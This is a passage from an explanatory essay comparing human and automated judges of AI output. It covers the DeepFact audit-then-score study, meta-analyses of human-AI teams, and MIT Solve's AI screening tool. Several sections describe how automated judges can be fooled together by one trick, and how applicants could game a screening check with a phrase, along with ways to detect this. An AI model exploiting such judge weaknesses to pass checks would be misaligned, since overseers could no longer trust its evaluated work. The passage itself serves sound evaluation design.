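Varied human jurors should be harder to exploit in this way. Suppose five jurors vote on each caption, and a trick fools each juror 30% of the time, independently. A majority would accept about 16% of the bad captions, while an automated judge on which the trick always works would accept all of them. Jurors might also notice the repeated phrase and warn each other. But if the trick relies on something most people share, such as trust in exact dates, a jury could lose most of this advantage.

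Automated judges can share the same failures. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that some rewrites of answers' emotional tone changed nearly every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. It also cites a 2026 study by Rao and Callison-Burch involving Jev, one of a cheaper class of judges called typed decision models. About 96% of language-model judges' verdicts on Jev's most confident mistakes repeated the wrong answer. A museum that bought a second judge from another company would get little protection against such mistakes. However, some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, which would make every good judge look wrong.

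The human side of the comparison still rests mostly on argument, because nobody seems to have tried the same tricks on a panel of people and a panel of models and compared how often the members of each panel failed together. People certainly share some blind spots. The radiologists, for example, missed many of the same cancers as the AI. Different automated judges can also catch errors that others miss, at least when those errors are accidental. In the test described on Manifund, no fabrication got past every model and method.

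### Experts who audit disputed claims

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, found that PhD-level specialists working alone did badly at checking long AI-written research reports. The researchers let the specialists choose reports on questions from their own fields and asked them to verify 40 claims in each. Some claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. Most of these were real sentences from the reports with an error added, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause and effect. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on them, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

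The specialists' 60.8% accuracy may not hold for ordinary claims, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained a planted error. Someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The specialists got about 87 right, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 claims with planted errors. They were too ready to accept claims, even in subjects they knew well.

Huang and colleagues then used *audit-then-score*. The specialists' first verdicts and reasons became the provisional answer key, and an AI agent searched the literature and checked each claim. Wherever the agent disagreed with the key, it had to submit evidence and reasons. A specialist compared the two cases and changed the key only if the agent's was stronger. The researchers scored the agent against the revised key and started the next round with that key. Each of the three audit rounds used a stronger agent, and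 accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The published percentages for the first audit correspond to these counts:

| Specialist's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Hidden claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent was right on 104 of the 143 claims (73%), more than the unaided specialists got right. The specialists who audited it got 115 right, more than either had alone. They usually recognised when the agent was wrong. Of the 23 claims that they had answered correctly and the agent had not, they gave up their correct answer on only four.

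However, they corrected none of the sixteen claims that both had got wrong. Reviewing only disagreements gives nobody a reason to reopen such claims. Stronger agents later disputed some errors that earlier agents had missed, but a mistake that no agent notices stays in the answer key.

The specialists were also seeing the claims again, and no comparison group took a second look without the agents' evidence, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The three audit rounds together, however, took only about a third of the specialists' total hours. Auditing fewer disputes saved effort but lowered accuracy. In a simulation using the recorded decisions, accuracy after the last round was 89.5% when three quarters of the disputes were audited and 76.2% when a quarter were.

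Huang and colleagues also had agents audit each other, and in every pairing the result was better than the audited agent's own work. They plan to use agents for most future updates, with experts checking periodically. They recognise that repeated updates could fit the answer key to the agents' habits, so they will have experts re-examine the key once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

Automated judges have also beaten people at much simpler checks. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compares human and automated judges on 522 AI-written summaries of customer-support conversations. They judged whether each summary covered the customer's problem, recorded what the support agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. An expert auditor's verdicts were the standard. A GPT-4o judge did better than human annotators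 on nearly every measure, even though the human verdicts were majority votes over three passes, and it worked about 15 times faster. Narrow questions that can be checked against the source suit an automated judge, but newer models would probably do even better.

### When adding a person helps

The specialists in *DeepFact* did better with an agent than either had done alone, but this isn't typical. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

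The average conceals two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI to work by itself (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which had the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
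|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Anyone who accepted the AI's answer about every hotel review would have scored 73%, so overruling it lowered people's score by four points on balance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. This hypothesis matters for a final check because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations.

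The losses were in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which is what most reviewers do. In tasks where people created something, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), though that could be due to chance. According to Recchia and colleagues, the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect in either direction.

For a newer analysis that covers generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results, 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The margin of error of this last estimate overlaps with that of the 2024 estimate, so it doesn't show that combinations have become worse since then. The researchers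 checked only thirty papers at each stage of the agents' work, so extraction errors could also have affected the result.

Comparing a combination of people and AI with whichever does better alone is slightly unfair to the combination. In a small experiment, either the people or the AI may do well by luck, and taking the higher score favours the lucky one. An organisation also doesn't always know beforehand which will be better. This unfairness probably explains only part of the combination's worse performance, and it doesn't justify assuming that a human check must improve the result.

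People may do better if they learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. AI explanations were associated with better combined performance when people received feedback on outcomes, and with worse performance when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so the feedback may not have been the cause.

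### Sending doubtful cases to people

In most of these experiments, the AI and the person both judged every item. An organisation can instead use software to decide the clear cases and give people the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments before 2024 that had divided the work in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In their 2026 analysis, experiments with divided tasks had better results, but they caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

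MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for social-impact projects, divides its screening between people and an AI tool. Its 2025 challenges drew more than 2,900 applications, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand, or about four minutes each. According to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, the tool halved the screening time.

The tool estimates the probability that an application would pass the first screening. It passes applications with high estimates, fails those with low ones and marks the rest "to review" for staff to decide. Successful applications go on to human reviewers in the next round. In *The Future of Grant-Making*, Wagh and Hanna, two members of the MIT Solve team, explain that AI was most reliable on objective criteria, such as whether a proposal contained the required parts. They recommend leaving questions like potential impact to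 people.

Staff also audited 80 of the applications that the tool had passed or failed by itself, about five hours' work at the usual rate. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that they agreed with the tool on 70. They would have failed eight that it passed and passed two that it failed. After looking again at those two, they decided that the tool had been right to fail one. Failing the other was a mistake, although reviewers thought that the project wouldn't have reached the semifinals.

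If MIT Solve dropped this audit, it would still discover many of the wrong passes, because people read those applications in the next round. It would miss the wrong failures, because nobody reads a failed application again and the "to review" pile contains only the cases where the tool was unsure. A second automated judge might not catch them either, if it makes the same confident errors as the first. A strong but unusual project could therefore be rejected without anyone at MIT Solve knowing it had applied.

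One mistake in an audit of this size leaves the tool's error rate very uncertain. MIT Solve doesn't report how many of the 80 applications the tool had failed, but suppose it was 40, chosen at random. One mistake among them would suggest that 2.5% of the tool's failures are wrong, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. Wrong failures are the mistakes that nobody else catches, so MIT Solve would learn more by auditing mainly applications that the tool failed.

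A random sample can also reveal that applicants are gaming the check. If the tool had wrongly passed some applications because of a phrase they contained, and these made up 5% of all the applications it passed, a sample of 40 would have an 87% chance of including at least one. The staff member reading it would still have to recognise that it was weak.

MIT Solve is considering letting the tool fail more applications. Staff rejected between 59% and 73% of the "to review" pile, depending on the category, and only 3% reached the semifinals. Failing 1,000 of these applications automatically would save about 65 hours, at four minutes each, and lose about thirty semifinalists. Raising the cutoff a little should lose fewer semifinalists per application removed, because the applications that staff advanced had higher estimates on average.

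People who decide doubtful cases should probably not see the tool's reasoning first. In 53% of cases where staff and the tool both failed an application, staff thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, also tested AI advice on MIT Solve's screeners. In the field experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 assessments of 48 projects, according to UMass' *The Explainable Edge for Subjective Evaluations?* Screeners with AI advice chose better than those without it. Adding written explanations made them follow the AI more often but didn't improve their choices, and may have led them to reject more of the promising unconventional projects.

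The same precaution applies to the random sample. For *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), people re-checked a random 20% of an automated judge's results and agreed with 261 of 272. If they could see each verdict as they worked, anchoring may explain some of the agreement. MIT Solve could avoid this by mixing the sampled applications into the "to review" pile without labels, so that staff judge them all the same way.
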